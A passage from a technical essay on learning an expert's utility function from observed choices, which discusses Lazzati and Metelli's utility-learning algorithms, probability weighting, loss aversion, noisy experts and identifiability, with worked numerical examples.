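| Correction | Significant differences in seven comparisons |
|---|---|
| None (expected utility) | 3 |
| Probability weighting within expected utility | 5 |
| Probability weighting, with separate weights for gains and losses | 5 |
| Loss aversion | 1 |
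| Loss aversion and probability weighting | 3 |
| Loss aversion, with weighting only for probabilities up to 0.1 or from 0.9 | 6 |

A short calculation suggests why only loss aversion helped. For a person whose utility is proportional to years of life, probability weighting alone would give 20 years a value of 0.65 in the direct gamble and 0.45 in the chained gamble (20; 10, 40), on a scale from 0 to 1. Loss aversion alone would give 0.69 and 0.73. Oliver's respondents gave the higher value in the chained gamble, as loss aversion implies. But a comparison with 30 people can easily miss a real difference, and parameters from money gambles may not apply to decisions about length of life. Oliver also points out that some respondents may not have used the sure outcome as their reference point.

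If a sure outcome misleads people, replacing it with a gamble might help. The lottery equivalents method does this by asking the person to compare a gamble between h and l with a gamble between x and l. Oliver (2005), in *Testing the internal consistency of the lottery equivalents method using health outcomes*, found this method somewhat inconsistent too. In a master's thesis, *Testing the internal consistency of the lottery equivalence method*, Verhaak (2023) tested it again with states of illness instead of years of life and an even chance in the fixed gamble. Participants made a series of choices instead of stating a probability. The chained values were still too high, both under expected utility and after a correction with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters.

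Probability weighting would distort this method too. If the fixed gamble offers an even chance of a return of 0.5 or nothing, the expert with linear utility finds it as good as a chance of about 0.128 of a return of 1. An observer who assumes expected utility would calculate U(0.5) / U(1) = 0.128 / 0.5 ≈ 0.26, which is below the true ratio of 0.5 and makes the expert appear risk-seeking. The standard gamble gave 0.65, which made the same expert appear risk-averse.

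### Varying the probability or the sure outcome

Another inconsistency arises between the two ways of finding an indifference point, varying the probability and varying the sure return. Oliver describes Hershey and Schoemaker's 1985 study, *Probability versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, as one of several showing that people generally give higher utilities when the probability is varied.

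Probability weighting alone cannot explain this, because both methods find values of x and q that satisfy the same equation, w(q) = (U(x) − U(l)) / (U(h) − U(l)). The difference can be explained by a reference point that depends on the question. Someone with linear utility and λ = 2.25 who starts from a sure return of 0.5 will want a probability of 0.69 before risking it for a return of 1. If the question instead fixes the probability at 0.69 and asks for an equally good sure return, the person has nothing to lose yet, so they may see both outcomes as gains and answer 0.69. The return with 69 per cent of the utility of a return of 1 is therefore 0.5 by the first method and 0.69 by the second.

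*Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) proposes numerical corrections for both methods, based on prospect theory. In the paper's experiment, the corrections removed the discrepancies between the two methods.

This problem need not affect Lazzati and Metelli's observer, who watches choices instead of asking for a number. Whichever quantity the observer varies, the expert faces the same kind of environment each time, with a sure return, a gamble and a known probability. If the expert's behaviour depends only on the current environment, the two searches must agree. If they disagreed, the expert's choices would also depend on earlier environments.

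### Expected utility as a standard

None of this settles how a person ought to choose, because someone can accept that their preferences should satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and still break them when answering questions about gambles. Decision analysts traditionally use expected utility both to work out which decision is best and to interpret the answers from which they measure utilities. Bleichrodt and colleagues use it only to work out the best decision. They would rather help people correct their biases in an interactive session, but if this is impossible they recommend basing decisions on the corrected utilities.

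The objection from human behaviour doesn't arise for a program built to maximise expected utility. For people, the defence works if the observer wants to advise the expert or act on the expert's behalf. To predict what the expert will do, the observer has to add the distortions back to the corrected U. In the example above, the corrected curve is U(y) = y. On its own, it implies that the expert will choose a gamble that returns 1.25 with probability 0.6 and 0.75 otherwise over a sure return of 1, but the weighting expert will refuse the gamble.

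To correct a bias, the observer must also know which answers contain it. An inconsistency between two gambles doesn't reveal this, and Oliver notes that it may be that neither value reflects what the person really wants. Average parameters such as 0.61 and 2.25 will over-correct some people and under-correct others. An observer who can choose the environments could estimate each expert's weights separately, as in the trade-off example, but this would take more measurements.

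### Experts whose choices are partly random

An expert may also fit the model on average but not choose the better action every time. Skalse and Abate describe a common way to model this, Boltzmann rationality, in which the expert takes every action with positive probability but favours those with higher value. If the value is expected utility and there are two actions, the probability of gambling is

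P(a₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βD(q))),

where D(q) is the advantage of the gamble over the sure return, and a larger β means fewer mistakes. The advantage is zero at q*, so the expert then takes each action half the time. The observer can no longer find q* from a sudden switch, but can look for the probability at which both actions are equally frequent.

The same is true of the entropy-regularised expert, who receives a bonus at every stage for randomising. In Lazzati and Metelli's environments the later actions do not affect the return, so the future bonus is the same after a₁ and a₂ and cancels out. More generally, the rule holds whenever the probability of gambling increases with D(q) and equals one half when D(q) is zero. This includes any error in judging D(q) that is equally likely to favour either action and doesn't depend on the gamble.

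Lazzati and Metelli give any extra actions the same effect as a₁, so a Boltzmann expert with four actions gambles only a quarter of the time at q*. An observer who groups the three sure actions and takes q* to be the point where the expert gambles half the time will overestimate it. With linear utility and β = 5, the estimate in a chain gamble would be 0.72 instead of 0.5. Comparing a₂ with a single sure action avoids this error.

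The rule fails if the expert favors one action regardless of its consequences. If a preference for a₁ is worth b units of utility, the reading is too high by b / (U(h) − U(l)). The observer can remove this error by swapping the actions, so that a₁ leads to the gamble and a₂ to the sure return. The second reading is then too low by the same amount, and the average of the two is q*. But swapping does not help if the expert dislikes gambling, because the dislike applies whichever action leads to the gamble.

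The rule can also mislead if the expert's utility function changes from one choice to the next. Suppose that at each choice an expert is equally likely to use y, y²/2 or the broken-line function from the earlier examples. The expert then starts to gamble more often than not at the median of the three functions' indifference probabilities. The medians are 0.417, 0.5 and 0.5 for the upper, middle and lower gambles, which gives U(1) ≈ 0.91. None of the three functions has this value at a return of 1, and their average there is exactly 1.

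Random choice has one advantage for the observer, who can use how often the expert chooses each action to infer how much better one action is. For a Boltzmann expert with two actions, the log odds of gambling are βD(q), which is linear in q with slope β(U(h) − U(l)). The slope is βU(1) in the lower gamble and β(2 − U(1)) in the upper one at H = 2. The ratio of these slopes determines U(1), so the observer doesn't need the middle gamble. With β = 5 and utility √(2y), the slopes are 7.07 and 2.93, which give U(1) = 2 × 7.07 / (7.07 + 2.93) ≈ 1.41, matching the true value of √2.

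Even environments without chance reveal something about the utility function if the expert is Boltzmann, because such an expert chooses a return of 1 over a return of 0.5 more reliably when the difference in utility is larger. But calculating utilities from these choice frequencies relies on the exact form of the noise and on β being the same in every environment. If the expert is more careful when the stakes are high, the calculation gives the wrong utility curve, although the point at which the expert chooses both options equally often is still q*.

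The indifference point q* can be slow to find. In the gamble (1.5; 1, 2), the expert with utility √(2y) and β = 5 has q* = 0.543, but still gambles 46.9 per cent of the time at q = 0.5. The observer needs about 1,000 choices to distinguish this frequency from 50 per cent with reasonable confidence.

### An expert with a different reward

Lazzati and Metelli assume that the observer knows the expert's reward. If the expert's reward differs from the one the observer uses, the recovered utility curve combines that difference with the expert's attitude to risk.

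Suppose an expert is risk-neutral but values a reward of r at any stage at √r. In the construction with three paths, the sure outcome of each chain gamble ends with a reward of 0.5, which the expert values at 0.707, and the risky one ends with 1 or 0. The expert is therefore indifferent in all three gambles when the probability of receiving 1 is 0.707. The observer calculates U(1) ≈ 1.71 and wrongly concludes that the expert is extremely risk-averse.

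The observer can detect this mistake by producing the same return from different rewards. In the middle gamble, (1; 0.5, 1.5), the sure return of 1 consisted of two rewards of 0.5, which are worth 1.414 to this expert. In the two-state construction, it consists of a reward of 1 followed by 0, which is worth 1, so the indifference probability drops from 0.71 to 0.29. For an expert who cares only about the sum of the observer's rewards, the two versions are the same gamble and must have the same indifference probability.

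The test also detects an expert who discounts later rewards. If second-stage rewards count for 10 per cent less and utility is otherwise linear, the three-path construction gives readings of 0.5 throughout and the correct U(1) = 1, whereas the two-state construction gives readings of 0.444, 0.556 and 0.556, which imply U(1) ≈ 1.11.

A larger disagreement about the reward may reverse the order of the outcomes, as it did for the patients who preferred the accident to chemotherapy. An expert who prefers the supposedly bad outcome to the sure return gambles at every q, while one who prefers the sure return to both outcomes never gambles. From either pattern, the observer can infer that the expert ranks the paths differently than assumed.

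The observer cannot detect every mistake in the model from the gambles, however. An expert's own valuation might depend only on the observer's total y, for example as √(2y), and the expert might be risk-neutral in that valuation. Every gamble would then give the same reading as for an expert who values y itself but has the utility function √(2y). The two experts act alike within these environments, so the observer can predict both with the same curve. The difference matters only if the observer wants to separate what the expert values from how the expert treats risk.

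### Mistaken beliefs about the probabilities

The expert may also be wrong about q. An expert who believes the chance of winning is w(q) makes the same choices between a sure return and a gamble as one who knows q but gives it the weight w(q), so the observer makes the same errors in both cases. For instance, an expert with linear utility who overestimates the chance of winning by 0.1 is indifferent at q = 0.4 in each chain gamble, and the observer finds U(1) ≈ 0.62.

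The observer may be able to separate the two explanations by changing the environment. Suppose the expert overestimates the probability of moving to one particular state. When that state pays the high reward, the reading is 0.4. If the observer makes it pay the low reward instead, the expert underestimates the chance of winning, and the reading becomes 0.6. If the expert's weights depend on the size of the outcome rather than on the state, swapping the rewards leaves the reading unchanged. If the expert misjudges the chance of winning whichever state pays the high reward, the observer can let the expert experience the gamble many times. Practice may correct a wrong belief, but it might not change a settled habit of overweighting small chances.

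Small errors in an expert's beliefs can cause large errors in the recovered utility. If the expert with the nearly flat utility function underestimates a one-in-fifty chance of winning the upper gamble by 0.01, the estimate of U(1) rises from 1 to 4/3. Skalse and Abate found a similar problem in learning an unknown reward, where even a mildly wrong transition function or discount factor can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

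### Learning the reward and the utility together

The obvious response to an uncertain reward is to learn it along with U. This is harder than learning U alone because the expert values an episode at U(r₁ + r₂ + …), and the observer would have to separate the effect of the rewards from that of U. With a single stage this is impossible, since the observer could attribute everything to either the reward or the utility.

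Additional stages help only in part. In a two-stage process with one optional task at each stage, suppose the observer even knew that the four possible episodes have utilities of 0 for doing neither task, 1 for only the second, 1.5 for only the first and 1.8 for both. Two explanations would remain. If the first task's reward is 1 and the second's is 0.5, the utility function passes through 1, 1.5 and 1.8 at returns of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the expert can be risk-averse throughout. If the second task's reward is instead 0.9, the function rises steeply between returns of 0.9 and 1, and the expert must be risk-seeking over part of the range. Both explanations fit every choice among these four episodes and any gambles between them.

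Lazzati and Metelli's observer avoids this ambiguity by setting the rewards, so that the return changes by known amounts. An observer who does not know the rewards can't do this, and Lazzati and Metelli leave the joint problem for future work.

Others have estimated both parts under different models of behaviour. In *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Ratliff and Mazumdar (2020) adjust the parameters of a risk-sensitive agent until its behaviour matches the data. The agent can include the features of prospect theory. They tested the method in a small grid world. Lazzati and Metelli point out that this agent randomises and considers only the current state, whereas their own agent may also consider the reward collected so far.

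A more ambitious aim is to learn the whole rule that connects the expert's goals to their behaviour, including any biases. Skalse and Abate report that Armstrong and Mindermann proved several impossibility theorems about this in 2018. If an algorithm learns both the reward and the rule from a single stream of behaviour, and favours the pair that is simplest overall, some degenerate solutions will always fit the data without capturing what the expert wants. In a standard gamble, for example, an indifference probability of 0.65 could come from an expert who is cautious, distorts probabilities, fears losses or undervalues the prize. Spare gambles can rule out some of these explanations, but only after the observer has decided which ones to consider.

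## What can be recovered when the environments cannot be chosen freely

The observer in Proposition 4.5 sets both the rewards and the transition probabilities, but many observers control only one of these. A casino can change what a roulette bet pays but not its probability of winning, while the organiser of a raffle with fixed prizes can change only the odds, by selling more or fewer tickets. Other observers control neither and have to learn from existing environments.

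### Fixed rewards

If the rewards are fixed, only finitely many returns are possible, whatever probabilities the observer sets. An episode collects one of at most SA rewards at each of its H stages, so there are at most (SA)ᴴ different returns. Some of these never affect the expert's choices, because at the last stage the expert takes the action with the highest reward whatever U is. This leaves at most SᴴAᴴ⁻¹ relevant returns, or 18 with three states, two actions and two stages. Between these returns, U can be any continuous increasing function without changing which policies are optimal.

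The observer may not even learn U at the relevant returns. In the original two-stage example, action a₁ gives a reward of 1, action a₂ gives 0.5, and the second stage adds 0, 0.5 or 1. Suppose the observer keeps these rewards and the initial state but can set every transition probability. The gambles (1.5; 1, 2) and (1; 0.5, 1.5) are available, but (0.5; 0, 1) is not, because no episode has a return of 0. That leaves two equations for the three unknowns U(0.5), U(1) and U(1.5).

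If no gamble involves a return of 0, halving every utility's distance from U(H) leaves all the equations true. For the broken-line expert, this changes the utilities at the three returns from 1.2, 1.5 and 1.6 to 1.6, 1.75 and 1.8 without changing any choice. Multiplying the distances by any other positive factor below 2.5 also leaves every choice unchanged, so U(0.5) could lie anywhere between 0 and 2. The observer learns how the three steps in utility between returns of 0.5 and 2 compare with one another, but not how they compare with the step from 0 to 0.5.

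The observer may be able to obtain the missing gamble by starting the episode in a different state. If the two actions yield 0.5 and 0 in that state, (0.5; 0, 1) becomes available and the chain determines all three values. But U(0.25) could still be anything between 0 and U(0.5).

The gaps matter less if the observer only wants to predict behaviour under the same rewards. Lazzati and Metelli prove that if two utility functions differ by at most e at every return an environment can produce, the expected utilities they assign to any policy in that environment also differ by at most e. The utility values at other returns matter only when the rewards change.

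### Fixed probabilities

Now suppose the observer can set the rewards but not the probabilities. Action a₁ leads to one state for certain, while a₂ leads to a high state with probability 0.3 and to a low state otherwise. The observer can't search for an indifference probability here. But it can still vary the sure return and find the certainty equivalent c of any two returns l < h that are at most H − 1 apart:

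U(c) = 0.3 U(h) + 0.7 U(l).

For the expert with utility √(2y), the certainty equivalent of 0 and 1 is 0.09, so the observer learns that U(0.09) = 0.3 U(1). The certainty equivalent of 0.09 and 1 is about 0.26, which gives U(0.26) ≈ 0.51 U(1). Repeating this step gives as many points between 0 and 1 as the observer likes, just as repeated halving does with even chances.

Mathematicians call c a quasi-arithmetic mean of l and h, which means we find it by applying U to both returns, averaging the results with fixed weights, and then applying the inverse of U. Two continuous, strictly increasing functions produce the same means for all pairs only if one is a positive affine transformation of the other. This is still true if the means match only for pairs that are at most H − 1 apart.

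Suppose V produces the same certainty equivalents as U. We take the returns in one window of length H − 1 and plot V(y) against U(y). The certainty equivalent of the window's two ends lies 30 per cent of the way up in both U and V, so its point is on the straight line joining the ends of the plot. The same is true between each new pair of neighbouring points. Every split divides a gap into 30 and 70 per cent of its old size, so the gaps shrink towards zero, and continuity makes the whole plot straight. Neighbouring windows overlap, so their straight pieces lie on one line. Since U and V agree at returns of 0 and H, they are the same function.

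One branch with a single known probability is therefore enough to identify U at every return, and any probability strictly between 0 and 1 works. But apart from coincidences, the observer needs infinitely many measurements even for U(1), and a finite number only narrows its range. This is because each measurement with a new sure return gives one equation but also adds a return whose utility is unknown, whereas varying q can give new equations about returns already in use.

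The observer can offer a sure return even if a₁ leads to either of two states at random, by giving both states the same rewards. But the expert's actions must affect the transitions. If they don't, taking the highest reward available in every state at every stage gives the highest total for every possible sequence of states. The expert therefore does best by always doing this, and the observer learns nothing about U.

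### A short list of environments

An observer may have to choose environments from a fixed list. Suppose the gamble (1.5; 1, 2) is available only at q = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The experts with utilities y²/2, y³/4 and y⁴/8 have indifference probabilities of 0.417, 0.339 and 0.271. All three take the sure return at 0.25 and gamble at the other two values, so the observer cannot use this gamble to tell them apart.

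Amin and Singh study the same restriction for an observer who wants to learn an unknown reward. Each observed policy imposes linear constraints on the reward, and the rewards that satisfy all of them form a region with flat faces. The observer can use at most B environments and wants to shrink this region as much as possible. Amin and Singh connect the problem to submodular maximisation, where each addition to a collection is worth less the more the collection already contains. They show that a greedy rule, which always picks the environment expected to give the most new information, is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

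Utility learning has the same linear structure, since an expected utility is a weighted sum of values of U. The greedy rule is therefore a natural choice here too, although Amin and Singh's guarantee covers only rewards. But the rule can't make up for a poor list of environments. The same three experts remain indistinguishable whatever order the observer tries the three values of q above.

### A single given environment

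An observer who has only one environment and no control over it cannot narrow down the set of compatible utilities. Lazzati and Metelli consider three uses of a recovered utility: predicting the expert's behavior in a new environment, imitating the expert, and judging how good a policy is by the expert's standards. For each use, they give an example in which the choice between compatible utilities makes a large difference.

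Proposition 4.1 concerns prediction when the transition probabilities change. Its example has two stages, with a reward of 0 at the first and 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1 at the second, depending on the state. The table gives the probability of each return and the values of two candidate utilities.

| Return | Under a₁ | Under a₂, original | Under a₂, new | U₁ | U₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
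| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.99 | 1.99 |

In the original environment, the observer sees the expert choose a₁. This is optimal if

(U(0.25) + U(0.75) + U(1)) / 4 ≥ (U(0.25) + U(0.75)) / 2,

which simplifies to U(0.25) + U(0.75) ≤ U(1). Both candidates pass easily, since the left-hand side is 0.03 for U₁ and 1 for U₂, and the right-hand side is 1.99 for both.

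The new environment changes only a₂, which now gives a return of 1 with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise. Under U₁, a₁ has an expected utility of 0.505 and a₂ has 0.597, so this expert switches to a₂. Under U₂, a₁ has 0.7475 and a₂ again has 0.597, so this expert stays with a₁. The two experts now have no optimal policy in common, although the observer could not tell them apart before.

The original choice shows only that the ratio t = (U(0.25) + U(0.75)) / U(1) is at most 1. In the new environment, the expert prefers a₁ if t is above 0.2 and a₂ if it is below. Both candidates fit the original choice, but t is about 0.015 for U₁ and 0.50 for U₂, so the expert would choose a₂ under U₁ and a₁ under U₂. An observer who could adjust the probability of a return of 1 in the new a₂ could distinguish the candidates. The expert is indifferent when this probability is (1 + t)/4, which is 0.254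 for U₁ and 0.376 for U₂, so any probability in between separates them.

Proposition 4.2 gives a similar example in which the rewards change instead. Two compatible utilities that differ only at a return of 1, where one is 0.9 and the other 0.8, lead to opposite actions. Proposition 4.3 is about imitation. A policy can be optimal, or as close to optimal as one likes, under one compatible utility and yet lose at least 1 in expected utility under another. Proposition 4.4 is about evaluating policies, and gives two compatible utilities under which the same policy has values of 0.1 and 1.1.

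These existence results show that a single environment can mislead the observer badly, but not how often this happens. U₁ is an extreme function that rises by only 0.02 up to a return of 0.75 and by 1.97 over the next 0.25. An observer willing to limit the slope of U to 5, for instance, can exclude U₁ but not U₂.

### Measuring compatibility from recorded episodes

So far, the observer has been given the expert's policy and the exact transition probabilities. Lazzati and Metelli also consider an observer who has only recordings of episodes from N given environments. This observer knows the rewards and can estimate the transition probabilities by sampling next states for any state, action and stage.

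Their main tool is the compatibility gap of a candidate utility U. This is the highest expected utility that any policy could reach under U, minus the expected utility of the expert's policy:

C(U) = J*(U) − Jᴱ(U).

The gap is zero if U makes the expert's policy optimal, and positive otherwise. In the original environment of Proposition 4.1, where the expert chose a₁, the utility √(2y) gives 0.837 to a₁ and 0.966 to a₂, so its gap is 0.129. With several environments, the observer adds up the gaps. Because estimates from finite data contain errors, the observer accepts every utility whose total is at most some threshold Δ, instead of requiring a total of zero.

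The algorithm CATY-UL tests a given utility in this way. For each environment, it carries out these steps:

1. It computes the return of every recorded episode and places it on an evenly spaced grid of returns, dividing its weight between the two nearest grid points. This gives an estimate of the expert's return distribution, and so of Jᴱ(U).
2. It estimates J*(U) by working backwards from the last stage to find the best action for every combination of state, stage and reward collected so far.
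3. It subtracts the first estimate from the second.

CATY-UL then adds the results and accepts U if the total is at most Δ. The number of exact running totals can grow exponentially with the horizon, but with the grid spaced at ε₀, the algorithm considers only about SH/ε₀ combinations of state and running total at each stage.

Theorem 5.1 assumes that the candidates are L-Lipschitz, so their slopes never exceed L. Given enough data, CATY-UL then has probability at least 1 − δ of accepting every candidate whose true total gap is at most Δ − ε and rejecting every candidate whose gap is above Δ + ε. The number of expert episodes needed per environment grows as N²H²/ε² for testing one candidate, apart from logarithmic factors, and as N⁴H⁴L²/ε⁴ for a guarantee that covers many candidates at once. Halving ε requires 4 times as many episodes for one candidate and 16 times as many for a large collection.

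The theorem does not cover gaps between Δ − ε and Δ + ε. If the observer sets Δ = 0, even the expert's own utility falls in this range, and CATY-UL may reject it. Setting Δ = ε guarantees that the expert's utility passes, but other utilities with gaps of up to 2ε may then pass too. An accepted utility is compatible with the observed behavior but need not be the expert's own. With perfect data from the first environment of Proposition 4.1, CATY-UL would accept both U₁ and U₂.

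In the standard-gamble environments, the gap can be insensitive to errors in a candidate utility function. A candidate with the wrong indifference probability has a positive gap only at values of q between its own and the expert's. Suppose the error is 0.05 and the gamble's outcomes are one unit of utility apart. Over 100 evenly spaced values of q, the gap is positive at about 5, and the gaps sum to about 0.125. With Δ = ε, the observer needs ε to be about 0.06 to be sure of rejecting this candidate. For H = 2, N²H²/ε² is then about 11 million episodes per environment, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

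Yet a single episode in each of these environments reveals the expert's first action, which is the only part of the policy that matters. The bound is large because it must cover environments where the observer can estimate the expert's expected utility only by averaging many episodes. An observer with standard gambles should observe the actions directly instead.

### Searching for one compatible utility

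CATY-UL requires a candidate utility as input. TRACTOR-UL finds one by starting from an arbitrary utility and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce the total gap. In each round, it computes the best policy for the current utility in every environment and simulates episodes to estimate how often that policy reaches each return. It then lowers the utility of returns that the policy reaches more often than the expert does, and raises the utility of those it reaches less often. Each change is the difference in frequency times a fixed step size.

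If the adjusted values no longer increase with the return, or rise too steeply, TRACTOR-UL replaces them with the nearest admissible function, a step called projection. After the last round, it averages the utilities from all rounds.

The first environment of Proposition 4.1 again gives a small example. Suppose the search starts from √(2y), the step size is 1 and the slope limit is 8. To keep the numbers few, we use only the returns 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1 and 2. The best policy for √(2y) chooses a₂, which reaches 0.25 and 0.75 with probability 0.5 each, while the expert reaches all four possible returns with probability 0.25. The algorithm makes these changes:

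| Return | Starting utility | Difference in frequency | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0, after projection |
| 0.25 | 0.707 | +0.25 | 0.457 |
| 0.75 | 1.225 | +0.25 | 0.975 |
| 1 | 1.414 | −0.25 | 1.664 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The new utility satisfies U(0.25) + U(0.75) ≤ U(1), so a₁ is the best action. With perfect data, the two return distributions match from then on, so the utility stops changing and the average approaches this utility.

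In the changed environment of Proposition 4.1, this utility gives 0.774 to a₁ and 0.499 to a₂, so it predicts a₁. A search started from U₁ would have stayed there, because U₁ is already compatible, and the prediction would have been a₂. The data don't determine which prediction is right, so the prediction depends on where the search starts.

Theorem 5.2 guarantees that after enough rounds the utility the algorithm returns has a total gap of at most ε, again with probability at least 1 − δ. It assumes that the expert's own utility obeys the slope limit, that the algorithm carries out the projection exactly, and that the observer has as much data as CATY-UL needs for many candidates. The number of rounds must be at least of order N⁴H⁴L²/ε⁴. With one environment, five stages, L = 2 and ε = 0.1, this expression is 25 million. The returned utility may differ from the expert's own, so it may still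 predict the expert wrongly in another environment.

Lazzati and Metelli's experiments suggest that far fewer rounds can be enough in practice. With data from a single environment, TRACTOR-UL converged much faster with large step sizes, and the best step size for one participant in their study was 100. They explain that one environment leaves many compatible utilities, so the algorithm can reach one without precise steps, and that the projection undoes much of each large step. In simulations with several environments, fewer utilities were compatible and the best step size could be much smaller. Adding environments changed the number of rounds needed, whereas adding states or actions only made each round slower.

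### What 15 people did in one environment

Fifteen members of the researchers' laboratory took part in this study. Each received a complete description of one environment with five stages, in which the rewards represented money. They then described what they would do in each state at each stage, depending on how much they had collected so far.

Ten of the 15 made choices that depended on the amount collected. Lazzati and Metelli take this as evidence for their model, because in earlier models of inverse reinforcement learning the expert's choices could depend only on the current state and stage. They also construct a four-stage environment in which the best policy that ignores the amount collected is worse than the best policy that uses it. They put the loss at 0.5, although the utilities they list give about 0.4.

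The other five participants do not contradict the model. An expert with a linear utility function, or an exponential one such as 1 − e⁻ʸ, suitably rescaled, ignores the amount already collected. With an exponential function, that amount multiplies every difference in expected utility by the same factor, so it never reverses a choice.

The result is weaker evidence that people maximise expected utility. People who respond to the running total might be following a different rule, such as playing safe after reaching a target or taking risks to make up for a disappointing start. The sample of fifteen colleagues describing hypothetical choices is also small and unusual.

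Neither this count nor the runs of TRACTOR-UL tested the construction in Proposition 4.5. The participants in the count faced one fixed environment, so the experiment did not vary a probability until they were indifferent and could not check whether several gambles gave consistent utilities. The runs of TRACTOR-UL tested how quickly the algorithm finds a compatible utility, not whether chained gambles recover the right one.

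### Other results that use several environments

Other researchers have used several environments to recover different unknowns. Amin and Singh consider an observer trying to recover an unknown reward, and they divide the obstacles into two kinds. Representational unidentifiability comes from the way we write rewards down. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) have the same optimal policies in every environment, so no experiment can distinguish them. Experimental unidentifiability comes from having seen too few environments, and well-chosen experiments can remove it.

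For utility functions, the convention U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H is meant to remove the first kind of ambiguity. But the example with fixed rewards shows that the distinction between the two kinds depends on what the observer controls. When no episode can have a return of 0, stretching the distances from U(H) leaves the optimal policies the same in every available environment, though an observer who could also set the rewards would notice the change.

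In the work of Cao and his co-authors, the observer also tries to recover a reward, but needs only environments or discount factors that differ enough. This is because the agent randomises, and how often it picks each action already shows how much better one action is than another.

*Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) is the work closest to utility learning. Its agent judges uncertain losses by a spectral risk measure, an average that gives more weight to worse outcomes. In the simplest version, the agent makes one decision, and the observer knows neither the risk measure nor the cost that the agent attaches to each state. In a version with an infinite horizon, the observer does not know the agent's discount factor either. The observer chooses how likely each action is to lead to each state, and can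 adapt these probabilities to the agent's earlier answers.

Cheng and colleagues assume that the observer starts with a finite list of candidates that includes the true one. They prove that for any two different candidates, under some technical conditions, there is an environment in which the candidates choose different actions. To allow for mistakes, their method reduces a candidate's weight instead of removing it from the list. The reduction depends on how much worse the agent's choices were than the best choices under that candidate, which is the same idea as the compatibility gap. Even with randomly chosen environments, the weight eventually concentrates on the true candidate. In simulations, this happened much faster when the algorithm designed the environments. They have in mind automated financial advice, where a program asks a client to choose between investments.

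| Work | Unknown | What the observer controls | What the observer can identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazzati and Metelli | Utility of the total reward | Initial state, transition probabilities and rewards | The utility at every return |
| Amin and Singh | Reward of each state | Transition probabilities | The reward up to a zero and a unit, unless it is constant |
| Cao and colleagues | Reward | Nothing, if the environments or discount factors differ enough | The reward up to a constant |
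| Cheng and colleagues | Costs, risk measure and, with an infinite horizon, discount factor | Transition probabilities | The true candidate on a finite list, in the limit |

Cheng and colleagues say that they use a finite list mainly for simplicity. If the observer already knows the costs, it can do without the list by means of certainty equivalents. Suppose the possible losses are 0, 0.5 and 1, and write W(p) for how bad the agent finds a loss of 1 with probability p and no loss otherwise. W rises from 0 to 1. For a spectral risk measure, a lottery in which the loss is at least 0.5 with probability s, and equal to 1 with probability t, is worth ½W(s) + ½W(t). The observer compares this lottery with a simple chance m of losing 1, and varies m until the agent is indifferent. Then

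W(m) = ½W(s) + ½W(t).

This has the same form as the equation for the certainty equivalent of an even chance, with W in place of U and probabilities in place of returns. If the agent gives some weight to every part of the distribution, W is continuous and strictly increasing, and the argument about quasi-arithmetic means shows that these answers determine W completely.

An agent might give half the weight to the average loss and half to the average loss in the worst fifth of outcomes. This agent finds a sure loss of 0.5 as bad as a one-in-six chance of losing 1, so W(1/6) = 0.5. Two further comparisons give W(1/12) = 0.25 and W(1/2) = 0.75. The observer can trace the whole curve with fixed rewards and no list of candidates, because W is a function of probability and this observer is free to choose the probabilities. The same observer couldn't trace U, because its unknown values lie at returns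 that the process never produces.
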